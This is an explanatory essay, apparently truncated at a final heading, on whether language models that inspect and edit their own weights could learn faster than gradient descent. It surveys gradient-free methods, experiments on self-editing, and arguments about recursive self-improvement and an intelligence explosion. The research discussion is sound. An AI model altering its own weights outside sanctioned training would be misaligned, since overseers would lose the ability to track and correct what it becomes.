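# Whether self-inspection and self-editing could let a model learn faster than gradient descent

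## Gradient descent and what learning faster would mean

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and what it computes depends on a set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training is the search for good values for the weights. Nearly every network in use got its weights from gradient descent, which measures how wrong the network is on some examples, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats. Training a large language model, a network that predicts and writes text, takes an enormous number of these steps. Developers usually freeze the weights when training ends, and improving them later takes another round of training.

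Language models can now write programs and reason about how networks work, so a model might be able to learn faster by opening the file that holds its own weights, finding what is wrong and writing in something better. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an openly available language model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights through a Python session. The model also received its graded answers to mathematics problems and could make up to 20 requests to run itself. They blocked every training routine and asked for a change that would clearly reduce the model's failures without lowering its accuracy.

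In one session, the model's opening diagnosis showed that 80.5% of its answers had hit the length limit and that 96% of the answers it did finish were correct. But this did not show which weights to change. To improve itself, the model still had to pick some of its 27 billion weights, choose new values for them, and find out whether the change had helped. Gradient descent already does the first two with little compute, so it is the standard that any faster method has to beat.

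### One step of gradient descent, worked through

Take a network with only two weights, w1 and w2. It multiplies its input x by w1, applies a function by the name of relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and multiplies the result by w2:

output = w2 · relu(w1 · x)

Suppose x is 3, w1 is 0.5, w2 is 2, and the right answer (the target) is 4. The forward pass runs the network on its input. It first computes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which relu leaves unchanged, and then 2 × 1.5 = 3, which is 1 below the target. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is. If we use half the squared error, the loss is ½ × (3 − 4)² = 0.5. The goal of training is to reduce the loss.

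Both weights contributed to the 3, so it is not obvious how much each should change. Working this out is called credit assignment. The gradient provides an answer, at least for small changes, because it gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The backward pass, or backpropagation, computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working back towards the input.

The first step is to calculate how the loss changes with the output. For half the squared error, this is output minus target, 3 − 4 = −1, so a small increase in the output lowers the loss by about the same amount. The weight w2 multiplies the hidden value, 1.5, so a small increase in w2 raises the output 1.5 times as much, and the gradient for w2 is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5. The weight w1 multiplies the input x, which is 3, so a small increase in w1 raises the hidden value 3 times as much. That raises the output by twice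 the change in the hidden value, because w2 is 2. The gradient for w1 is therefore −1 × 2 × 3 = −6.

Both gradients are negative, so increasing either weight lowers the loss, and w1 has four times the effect of w2. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number called the step size. With a step size of 0.01, w1 goes from 0.5 to 0.56 and w2 from 2 to 2.015. The output is now about 3.39, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.19. Two more steps, each with newly computed gradients, bring the loss near zero.

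| Steps taken | w1 | w2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 3.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.560 | 2.015 | 3.39 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 2.025 | 3.63 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.620 | 2.032 | 3.78 | 0.025 |

A person who looks at the formula can do better by setting w1 to 2/3 and leaving w2 alone, which gives an output of exactly 4 in one step without a gradient. The hope behind self-editing is that a model could change its own weights this directly. Editing by hand works here because the whole network fits on one line and anyone can see what each weight does.

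The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment as turning feedback into improvements to a strategy with many interacting parts. This was a hard problem before backpropagation became standard. The essay describes an early attempt by the computer scientist John Holland, whose classifier systems used a scheme called the bucket brigade. A rule that produced a good result received a reward and passed part of it back to the rules that had activated it. But a rule could accumulate reward by activating useful rules while contributing nothing itself. Some researchers gave up on local credit and scored whole sets of rules together. Backpropagation also passes credit back along a chain, but the amount that reaches each part is calculated from derivatives, so a weight that made no difference to the output gets a gradient of zero.

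### Why the gradient is cheap

A more obvious way to get the same list is to change each weight slightly in turn, rerun the network, and measure how the loss changes. In the example, raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the loss by about 0.006, which gives the slope of −6 almost exactly. But this method takes one run per weight, plus one for the unchanged network, so two weights take three runs and 27 billion weights take 27 billion and one.

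Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with roughly as much computation as a few forward passes, and that number of passes does not grow with the number of weights. The survey *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) gives the argument. The forward pass is a sequence of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and exponentials. Each operation's local slope can be computed in a fixed number of steps from values that the forward pass has already produced. (In the example, the slope for w2 was the hidden value 1.5.) The backward pass goes through each link between an operation and its inputs once and does a fixed amount of work there. So if the forward pass takes T operations, computing the value and the entire gradient together takes at most C × T operations, where the constant C depends only on which elementary operations are allowed.

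This is possible because the backward pass reuses intermediate results. Both gradients in the example used the −1, and in a deep network the slope at a late layer is used to compute the gradient of every earlier weight. Multiplying a thousand numbers together, for instance, takes 999 multiplications. Computing the slope of the product with respect to each number separately takes about a million, while the backward pass computes all thousand slopes in a few thousand.

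The review *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits Phil Wolfe with observing in 1982 that computing a gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the work of computing the function, and traces the name "cheap gradient principle" to Andreas Griewank. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that computing the whole gradient of a polynomial takes at most five times as many operations as computing the polynomial. Their result also appears with a constant of 3, which counts only certain multiplications and divisions. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives Griewank and Walther's constant as below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the usual multiple at about 4 to 5. These numbers measure slightly different things,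 but the differences hardly matter here because 3 and 6 are both very small beside 27 billion.

A rule of thumb for how much computation a language model needs goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If a model has N weights, a forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), and a training step takes about 6N. *CWM* (2025) explains that each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, which makes 2N. The backward pass takes twice as many operations, because each layer has to compute slopes for both its weights and its inputs, and the layer before it needs the input slopes. A model with 27 billion weights therefore needs about 54 billion operations per token for a forward pass and 162 billion for a training step. Testing the weights one at a time would take about nine billion times as many operations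 as the training step.

The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in a model whose layers are around 8,000 numbers wide, attention takes more computation than the rest of the model only beyond about 64,000 tokens of text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) gives the same formula with the caveat that actual compute also depends on the implementation.

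The main drawback of backpropagation is how much memory it uses. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the computer has to store them or compute them again. How To Scale Your Model calculates that storing all of them would take about 84 terabytes for a model with 64 layers of width 8,192 that processes four million tokens at once. In practice, engineers store a fraction of the values and recompute the rest, which saves memory but takes more computation. A method that used only forward passes would not need to store or recompute these values. Fan and colleagues list a related advantage of their approach, which is that it runs the model the same way as when the model is serving users.

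A forward pass and a score yield one number. For a small multiple of the same work, a backward pass yields one number for each of the model's N weights. Gradient-free methods improve weights from scores alone, so they give up a lot of information. A model that edits itself starts with the same disadvantage unless it can learn something useful by reading its weights.

### Where gradient descent is weak

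The gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes in the weights. In the example, the slopes at the starting point predicted that a step of size 0.01 would lower the loss by 0.38, which is close enough to the actual drop of 0.31. For a step ten times as large, the same slopes predict a drop of 3.8, which is impossible because the loss starts at only 0.5 and cannot go below zero. Instead, w1 jumps to 1.1 and w2 to 2.15, the output rises to about 7.1, and the loss rises to about 4.8. The step is in the right direction but too large, and the gradient alone cannot show that it is too large.

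The gradient can also be zero while the loss is still high. Suppose w1 had started at −0.5. Then relu would receive −1.5 and return zero, the output would be zero, and small changes to either weight would make no difference. Both gradients would be zero, so gradient descent would leave the weights unchanged, with a loss of 8. Someone reading the formula would see that w1 has the wrong sign. Large networks have many paths from input to output and seldom get stuck so completely, but the example shows that inspecting the weights can reveal a fault that the gradient does not.

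A gradient is accurate only near the point where it was computed, so training takes many steps. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* demonstrates this with two variables, on a smooth valley about 33 times as steep in one direction as in the other. Gradient descent needed 149 steps to bring the error below one hundred-millionth of its starting value and keep it there. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of steepness. Knowing how the slopes change would allow better steps, but for a model with N parameters, the full table of these changes has N² entries, and by standard estimates it takes about N times as much computation as the gradient.

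For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, mathematicians have proved lower limits on the number of gradients a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Those limits apply to methods that treat the function as a black box and see only the values and slopes it returns. According to the survey, they do not apply to a method that also knows how the function is put together. This is probably the best theoretical argument that self-inspection could help, since a model with access to its own weights has the complete formula. But the argument shows only that these limits don't rule out faster learning. Backpropagation also has the complete formula, and uses it to compute slopes. A self-editing model would have to extract something more from the formula, and no theorem guarantees that it can.

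Gradient descent also needs a lot of data. Each example's gradient is right for that example but only roughly right for the task as a whole, so training has to average over many examples to reduce this noise. According to the survey, once the noise dominates, halving the tolerated error on bowl-shaped problems takes at least four times as many examples. Small game-playing networks show how much data training can take. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained networks of 13,586 weights to play Atari games, giving each 10 million steps of play, or more than 700 steps per weight. Two small networks for nine-by-nine Go took 2.6 million games of self-play.

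Games are also difficult because they give little feedback. A model learning to predict text finds out the right answer at every token, while a model learning to act finds out much less. In an example from *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the critical action comes at time 12 and the payoff at time 32, and nothing in the feedback links the two. The learner also doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. One common remedy, the policy gradient, credits a reward to all the actions that came before it. Over enough attempts, good actions get more credit than bad ones, but any single estimate is very noisy and may point in the wrong direction.

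Language models that learn from graded answers are in the same position. In the task that Fan and colleagues set, an answer scores 1 if it finishes in time and matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. An answer can run to 16,384 tokens, so the model may get one bit of feedback for thousands of choices. Someone who reads a failed answer often learns much more than the score shows, for instance that the model reached the right result and then repeated one sentence until it hit the token limit. If a model could turn such observations into weight changes, it would be using evidence that the score leaves out.

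The last weakness is forgetting. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the examples it currently has and does nothing to protect what the weights did for other inputs. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim added 10,000 facts to a language model one after another. With ordinary training on the new facts, the model could recall at most 36.3% of them at the end, and its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose above 1,000. The two models Kim had trained from scratch scored 46.4 and 52.1. This is a single experiment by an independent researcher proposing a rival method, and a long sequence of one-fact updates is a hard case for training. Mixing old data in with the new usually reduces the damage but requires more training.

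A small edit in the right place might avoid the problem because it would leave most of the weights unchanged. But it might cause the problem if the weights it changes also serve another purpose.

### What "faster" could mean

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious version of the claim in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They call Adam and Muon, two standard rules for turning gradients into weight changes, "tiny symbolic optimizers", and expect language models that reason about weights to replace them soon. Whether that would make learning faster depends on how speed is measured.

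One way to measure learning speed is by the number of examples needed, and by that measure a language model writing weights directly has, in one case, far outdone gradient descent. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes how Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, write a network that plays a version of the game Breakout. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, with no tools and no chance to test them. Its network scored 517, while a network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training.

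However, Astra had the game's rules and source code, while the trained network had to learn the rules by playing, and Astra had presumably read a good deal about Breakout in training. The written network's advantage also did not hold everywhere, and a method that needs fewer examples can still end up worse. Kundu lists the original study's scores for another game, Seaquest, where the written network scored 53.1 and easily beat the trained one at 100 million steps, but lost to it at 500 million, by 53.1 to 88.9.

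An edit can use almost no data and still require a lot of computation. A model that reasons about its weights runs forward passes throughout, at about 2N operations for every token it writes. By the rule of thumb above, writing three tokens of reasoning takes as much computation as training on one token, and testing the edit takes more. The self-editing experiment allowed 20 requests, but a single request could cover 256 answers.

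Elapsed time can vary independently of both. In ordinary training, engineers often process a large batch of examples in parallel and take one step based on the average gradient. This can sharply reduce the number of sequential steps, and therefore the elapsed time, while total computation may stay about the same. Measured time can also leave out earlier training. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) cites TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from small tables of data. On a new table, it takes under three seconds to beat a combination of rival methods that had four hours of tuning. Those three seconds are what matters to a user with one table, but they exclude TabPFN's earlier training on millions of artificial tables.

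Finally, learning faster could mean needing less human work, which Fan and colleagues stress. They say that improving a finished model normally takes specialists, a large cluster and a training pipeline, and suggest that it may eventually take only a conversation. Each session behind their largest gains ran for a few hours on a single graphics processor. But the researchers supplied 3,000 practice problems with reference answers, a protected environment to work in, a ready-made function for weakening a chosen pattern in the model's internal states, and an automatic test comparing the edited weights with the unedited ones. Some of the work of training had therefore become work on setting up the session. Much of that setup could be reused for the next model, which would save work, though a training pipeline can also be reused.

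### Three ways for a model to change itself

Neural network theory does not require weights to come from gradient descent. As Garrido Merchán observes, the classical theorems show that a network with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but they do not provide a method for finding those weights. The term "self-editing" tends to cover all three of the quite different ways a model can take part in its own improvement.

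The model can write weight values directly. In the two-weight network, this means replacing 0.5 with 2/3. In a large model, the edit is more likely to be a short program that alters thousands or millions of weights by a rule, but the model still chooses where the rule applies and how strong it is. Takehi and colleagues coined the term "weight-space programming" for using a general-purpose language model to read, write or change a network's weights by reasoning. Researchers differ on how much testing the term allows. Garrido Merchán's definition rules out observing the network's behavior before the weights are final, whereas Takehi and colleagues allowed up to 50 rounds of forward passes in some of their experiments, and Fan and colleagues built their sessions around repeated tests. Below, a "self-edit" is a change to a model's weights whose location and values the model itself chooses.

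A model can also apply a learned update rule. Researchers train a network, usually by gradient descent, to produce good weight changes quickly when new data arrive. In the small example, a second network could be trained to take the input, output and target and return the changes to w1 and w2. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) calls such systems learned operators and distinguishes them from general-purpose models that weren't trained for this task. Learned operators include hypernetworks, which output the weights of another network, and much of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The earlier training builds credit assignment into the rule, so nobody has to reason about individual weights during the update.

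The remaining possibility is to change the data or code used in training. In the example, that would mean picking a more useful input than x = 3, or finding that a step size of 0.012 works better than 0.01. A system called SEAL does this by writing its own training examples and settings, which its makers call "self-edits". Gradient descent on that material then changes the weights. The model influences what the next training run teaches, but the backward pass still determines which weights to change.

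## Does access to the weights say which ones to change?

A skeptic would argue that full access to its weights is not enough for a model to know which ones to change or what values to give them. Reading a weight gives its current value but not the effect of changing it. That effect depends on the other weights, and a weight may take part in many behaviors, so a change that helps with one thing may harm another. A self-editing system therefore needs information about the effects of its edits. It can calculate them, as gradient descent does, try edits and score the results, or predict them from a theory of its own workings.

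A weight's value alone doesn't show which way to change it. In the two-weight network from the previous section, w1 was 0.5, w2 was 2, and the gradient for w1 was −6, so increasing w1 lowered the loss. If w2 is −2 instead and everything else stays the same, the output becomes −3 and the gradient for w1 becomes +42, so w1 has to decrease, even though its value is still 0.5. Someone who knows both weights, the formula and the example can work out the direction, but only by doing the same multiplications as the network.

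Some faults do show in the values of the weights. Fan and colleagues gave their 27-billion-weight model a copy of itself in which they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. The model found the damaged matrix by comparing weights. The largest weight in that matrix was 1,397 times the median, while no other matrix the model compared went above about 162 times. But the researchers had made the noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of the weights, and an undamaged model that is bad at geometry need not contain any weight that looks out of place.

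There is good evidence that the same weights contribute to many behaviors. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to all the weights of language models and scored 500 altered versions on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and the rankings on different tasks agreed less in larger models. If a model tests its edits only on mathematics problems, the results won't show whether it has become worse at other tasks.

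*The Credit Assignment Problem* gives an example of how a theory of the system helps. A company with falling profits knows enough about its production and sales to trace the fall to, say, poor product quality, and from there to a part of the production line, so it doesn't have to fire people at random and see whether profits recover. A self-editing model would need comparable knowledge of its own layers. Without that knowledge or gradients, it would have to search for the right weights to change by trial and error.

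### How many bits a blind search needs

Suppose a model has 800 million weights and changing 16 of them in the right way would improve it. Identifying one weight takes about 29.6 bits of information, so identifying 16 takes about 473, or 429 after subtracting the 44 bits that specify their order. Specifying a new 16-bit value for each of the 16 weights takes another 256 bits.

A test whose only outcomes are to keep or reject an edit gives at most one bit of information, and it gives that much only when both outcomes are equally likely. If one edit in a hundred passes, a test gives about 0.08 bits on average. If exactly one set of 16 weights would work, finding it would take at least 429 tests, even if each test could rule out half of the remaining sets. Trying the sets one at a time could take about 10^129 tests.

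*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports successful edits that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights, made to itself. One of them changed 16 numbers, even though the count seems to prove that blind search for an edit of this size is hopeless. The count is wrong in two places.

The weights are grouped into tensors, named blocks of weights that do the same job in one layer. The 16 numbers formed one complete tensor, so the model only had to pick one tensor out of 318, which takes about 8.3 bits. Nearly all of the 429 bits would be needed only to rule out scattered combinations of weights that nobody had a reason to try.

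The more serious mistake is to assume that only one edit works. If a fraction p of the edits under consideration would help, a random search needs about 1/p tries on average, however many weights the model has and however improbable any particular edit is. For the same small model, GPT-6 Astra wrote an edit that Ling and colleagues' random sampler would produce about once in 130 million draws (27 bits), but the best of a few hundred random edits did just as well.

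The 1/p rule assumes that the test can identify a good edit. Suppose that one edit in 100 helps, and that a noisy test passes every helpful edit and one in 20 of the others. Out of 1,000 edits, 10 good ones pass along with about 50 that do nothing or do harm, so five out of six kept edits are bad. Longer tests reduce the noise but take more computation. If testing each edit takes 128 questions at up to 8,192 tokens each, 100 edits can take 105 million tokens of forward passes. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, that is as much computation as training on 35 million tokens.

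A useful change can also contain very little information, even when finding it takes a lot. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers to adjust a model with 7.6 billion weights, raising its score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. They set the strengths of fixed patterns of change, each of which alters a great many of the model's weights at once.

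Gradient-based reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, found those 208 bits. The training used 90,000 graded answers (four answers to each of 7,500 problems, three times over), and each right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit. The size of the gain depends on how the untrained model is measured. In another comparison in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% and the 13-number version scores 91.8%.

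Still, the result shows that much of the difficulty lies in finding a few patterns of change that matter. With 13 numbers to adjust, even the crude method of changing each one in turn would take 14 runs per step, compared with 7.6 billion for the full set of weights.

### Searching with scores alone

Finite differences, the previous section's method of changing one weight at a time, takes N + 1 forward passes for N weights. Another method needs less compute. It changes all the weights at once in a random direction, measures how fast the loss changes along that direction, and attributes that slope to each weight in proportion to how much the weight moved.

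In the two-weight example, the true gradient is (−6, −1.5). Suppose the random direction raises both weights equally, (+1, +1). The slope along it is −6 − 1.5 = −7.5, so the estimated gradient is (−7.5, −7.5). If the direction is (+1, −1), the slope is −6 + 1.5 = −4.5, and the estimate is (−4.5, +4.5), which has the wrong sign for w2. Each estimate is poor, but their average is exactly (−6, −1.5). However many weights there are, each estimate takes only two forward passes, one with the weights moved forward along the direction and one with them moved back.

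The noise grows with the number of weights, N. The squared length of a single estimate is on average about N times that of the true gradient, and nearly all the excess is in irrelevant directions. The steps have to be about N times smaller to keep this noise from overwhelming the signal, so training takes about N times as many steps. That would make the method useless for a model with billions of weights.

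In practice the slowdown is far smaller than a factor of billions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) used a version called MeZO for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular task. On a model with 13 billion weights, MeZO came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps, 32 times the 625 that ordinary fine-tuning took, and needed a twelfth of the memory.

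Their explanation is that the loss around a well-trained model curves strongly in only a few directions, so the number of steps depends much more on how many such directions there are (the "effective rank") than on the number of weights. In their preliminary experiments, MeZO worked only when a prompt made the task resemble the text prediction the model had learned in its original training. That training, done by gradient descent, had made the search easy.

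MeZO also shows how little information such a search collects. Each step yields one number, the slope along a random direction, and a computer can regenerate the directions from a stored seed. So a record of fine-tuning a 66-billion-weight model fits in less than 0.1 megabytes.

MeZO still falls short of gradient training on some kinds of task. *AdaMeZO* (2026), which proposes an improvement on MeZO, reports that gradient fine-tuning averaged 73.0 and MeZO 64.8 for a model with 350 million weights trained on 16 examples per class. The two were close on one test of judging sentiment, at 91.8 and 90.6, but far apart on sorting questions by topic, at 85.0 and 67.3.

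Evolution strategies take the same idea in a slightly different direction. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, create 30 copies of a model at each step, add different random noise to the weights of each copy, and score them all. If εᵢ is the noise in copy i and Zᵢ is how far its score lies above or below the average, measured in standard deviations, the update is

new weights = old weights + α × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀) / 30

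where α sets the size of the step. The model moves towards the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights, so it was a surprise that 30 were enough for billions.

Qiu and colleagues compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two standard gradient-based reinforcement learning methods. They used the Countdown task, in which a model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Each method used the same total number of scored questions in training.

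| Model | Before (%) | PPO (%) | GRPO, groups of 30 (%) | Evolution strategies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, and in most cases needed less than a fifth of the question evaluations to match it. This is probably the strongest result for learning without backpropagation. But reinforcement learning also relies on a noisy estimate of the gradient, described in the previous section, which involves a random choice at every token, while evolution strategies make one random draw per copy and credit the whole draw. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the advantage of evolution strategies, though they say direct evidence is still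 missing. The result doesn't show that random noise beats the gradient where the right answer is known at every token, and it comes from a single arithmetic game, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

### How common good edits are

If the fraction of helpful edits decides how hard the search is, somebody ought to measure it. Gan and Isola did. They define the solution density as the probability that small random noise, added to all the weights, raises a model's score by at least some margin m:

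δ(m) = P[score(weights + noise) ≥ score(weights) + m]

One study measured the share of random weight changes that improve a model, and found that it rose steadily with size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In small or untrained models, improvements are so rare that finding one takes a clever search, which the study calls the "needle in a haystack" regime. Large trained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of improvements, so random guessing works.

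One training method relies on random guessing. It tries a few thousand random changes to a model's weights, scores each altered model, keeps the best 50, and has them vote on every answer. It never estimates how much any individual weight contributed to the score. For models of up to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies when given equal computation for training. With 2,000 guesses on a cluster of 200 processors, a 7-billion-weight model reached 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

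A good part of this success comes from the voting. The single best guess did much worse than the vote of 50, and voting improved the rival methods too. The 50 models can be combined into one, but this was done with gradient descent. In a test with a 1.5-billion-weight model, it raised the GSM8K score from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the vote.

The gains are also partly superficial. On GSM8K, Gan and Isola separated answers that had been wrong from correct answers the grader had rejected for their format. Format repairs accounted for 19.0 percentage points and newly solved problems for 12.3, offset by a loss of 0.7 points. Fixing the format helps anyone who uses the model, but it isn't the same as learning to solve a problem.

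In a small experiment, they trained a network to continue several kinds of curve, such as waves, straight lines and steps, and then tried 1,000 random changes to see which best continued a straight line. Around the untrained network, small changes had almost no effect on the predictions. Around the network trained on many kinds of curve, different changes produced different continuations, and some fitted well. A third network, trained only on straight lines, was already close to perfect, so the changes had little to improve. These results suggest that thickets of good edits form where earlier training has built a range of abilities and the model is not yet making full use of the one the task needs.

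This answers much of the bit-counting argument, but it gives little reason to expect fast learning through self-inspection. Where good edits are dense, a model can find one without understanding its own weights, so its success is poor evidence of insight. Good edits may also become rare as the model improves. Gan and Isola's gains flattened as they added guesses, and they think further progress may require leaving the thicket for regions where good settings are rare again. A search there would need either gradients or knowledge of how the network works.

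### The case for a designer

All the methods so far use gradients or scores. The optimistic argument is that a designer who understands a mechanism can, unlike these methods, make a large change in several places at once where each part would do harm alone.

Even the two-weight network shows this. Suppose it has to output 4 when x is 3 and 0 when x is −3. It starts with w1 at −0.5 and w2 at −1, so both weights have the wrong sign. The table gives the loss, summed over the two examples.

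| Change | w1 | w2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | −1.00 | 9.125 |
| Correct w1 only | 0.67 | −1.00 | 18 |
| Correct w2 only | −0.50 | 2.00 | 12.5 |
| Correct both | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.01 | about 0 | −0.86 | 8 |

Either correction alone makes the network worse, so a keep-or-reject test would reject it. Gradient descent shrinks w1 towards zero and gets stuck with a loss of 8. Someone who sees what the two weights do together can fix the network by changing both at once. Blind search is unlikely to find the right pair in a large model, because 800 million weights form about 3 × 10^17 pairs, and the search would also have to find the right values. If large networks contain many faults of this kind, a model that understood itself could learn things that gradient descent would miss.

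Hopes for such a designer are much older than language models. Ling and colleagues trace them to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a still better machine, which could do the same, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends on the machine being good at designing machines like itself, but Good did not have to explain how it would design them.

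In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a jump in ability at "the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory", and adds that being able to rewrite its own source code is not enough. So the best-known advocate of rapid self-improvement accepts the skeptics' main premise, that a system needs more than access to know what to change. He and the skeptics disagree about whether a system can acquire the theory and how much it would gain from it.

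To describe the gain, the essay contrasts a steady income with interest that earns further interest. If ability y grows at a constant rate m, then y = mt. If the rate is proportional to current ability, then dy/dt = my, and y grows exponentially. A summary of Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) concludes that a process turned on itself should either flatline or explode, with almost no chance of anything in between. But that depends on the returns. If the rate grows only with the square root of ability, then y grows with the square of time, which is neither a flatline nor an explosion. Any power of y between 0 and 1 gives intermediate growth, so the range is not narrow mathematically, though how fast such growth would look to people also depends on m. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the returns on reinvested thinking as the central question.

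The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Hanson expects improvements to accumulate slowly and gradually. Applied to weights, this would mean that a model's ability consists of many separate pieces, each needing its own edit. Yudkowsky's view requires a few mechanisms on which much else depends. The specialized improvements that Gan and Isola found fit Hanson's view a little better, since random changes produced models that were better at one task and worse at another. But random changes are very unlikely to produce a coordinated redesign, so their experiment can't rule one out.

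A reader who objected to *Hard Takeoff* in a comment expected the program of a working AI to be short and already well optimized, with the "mind" coming out of a learning process. Today's language models fit this description. An AI that understood every line of its source code would know how training works but not what training had put into its weights. To redesign itself, it would therefore need a theory of learned weights, which human researchers have only in fragments.

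In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), leading language models edited weaker ones without gradients, using sixteen examples of a task. The edits they finished matched fine-tuning, and the sparsest changed only a few thousand weights. The editors also drew on what they already knew about the tasks. When they had only the sixteen examples to rely on, only the strongest editors stayed close to fine-tuning. In a test with a 7-billion-weight model, the six completed edits averaged 89.7%, against 73.0% for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses less memory. Overall, though, the paper concludes that writing weights adds "legibility, not accuracy", meaning that people can read what an edit does, but the edited model usually performs no better than a fine-tuned one.

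These results support the optimistic argument's claim that knowledge can substitute for data. They don't yet support the claim that a designer can find solutions gradient descent can't, because an edit that only matches fine-tuning isn't evidence of that. There is even less evidence so far for Good's further step, that a better model would be a better designer. When Ling and colleagues let their model keep editing itself, it did about as well on average with an editor frozen in its original state as with one that received the improvements. The model was small and its edits mostly fixed one fault, so this is weak evidence about much stronger systems.

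### Can a model predict an edit without running it?

A designer is useful only if it can tell good changes from bad ones before testing them all. For very small edits, the gradient can do this, since multiplying the change in each weight by its gradient and adding up the results estimates how much the loss will change. But a system that uses the gradient is relying on backpropagation again. These estimates also fail for large changes, as the previous section showed, and large changes are what make a designer attractive.

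Algebra gives the exact effect of a few edits. In the two-weight network, doubling w1 and halving w2 leaves the output unchanged for every input, because multiplying relu's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Larger networks have many such symmetries. A designer can use them to identify pointless edits, but they don't help to find one that works.

Calculating exactly how an arbitrary edit changes a model's output requires doing the arithmetic of the forward pass. If a model with 27 billion weights tried to work through its 54 billion operations per token in writing, at the generous rate of one token per operation, it would write 54 billion tokens to predict one, and each of those would take another 54 billion operations. Running the edited copy instead would predict the same token with 54 billion operations in total. A prediction saves computation only if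 it skips nearly all of the detail, for example by treating a whole layer as doing one job. Only experience with a given network can show whether such a summary is accurate enough to choose an edit.

To edit itself, a model needs an edit that is likely to help and a way of checking it, and both can be imperfect. It can inspect and run a copy of its own weights like any other file, so it doesn't need a special point of view. Some skeptics think that logic rules out self-prediction altogether. *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a blog post that consists mostly of a conversation with the chatbot Claude, appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and argues that a system can't see itself from outside, as a programmer sees code. But the theorem concerns what consistent formal systems can prove about arithmetic, and a model doesn't need to prove every truth about itself to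 find a useful edit.

There is little practical evidence on whether a model can predict an edit's effects, and it is not very favorable. In one of Fan and colleagues' sessions, the 27-billion-weight model compared its hidden states (the numbers it computes internally for each token) on answers that finished and answers that ran out of tokens. It found a clear difference in a late layer and removed the corresponding pattern, expecting to finish more often. Tests showed that the edit did harm, and after eight runs the model reported that every edit had made things worse. It eventually succeeded with a much weaker change in an early layer, which it needed the tests to find.

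The model's diagnosis of the damaged copy was only partly correct. It identified the corrupted matrix, but its first attempt at a repair capped the large weights too tightly, and more answers ran out of tokens. A looser cap raised the copy's score on new problems from 0% to 33.0%. The model had also capped weights in 19 other matrices, which it had taken to be part of the fault. When Fan and colleagues applied only its change to the corrupted matrix, the copy scored 55.0%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%.

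## What people can and cannot observe about their own learning

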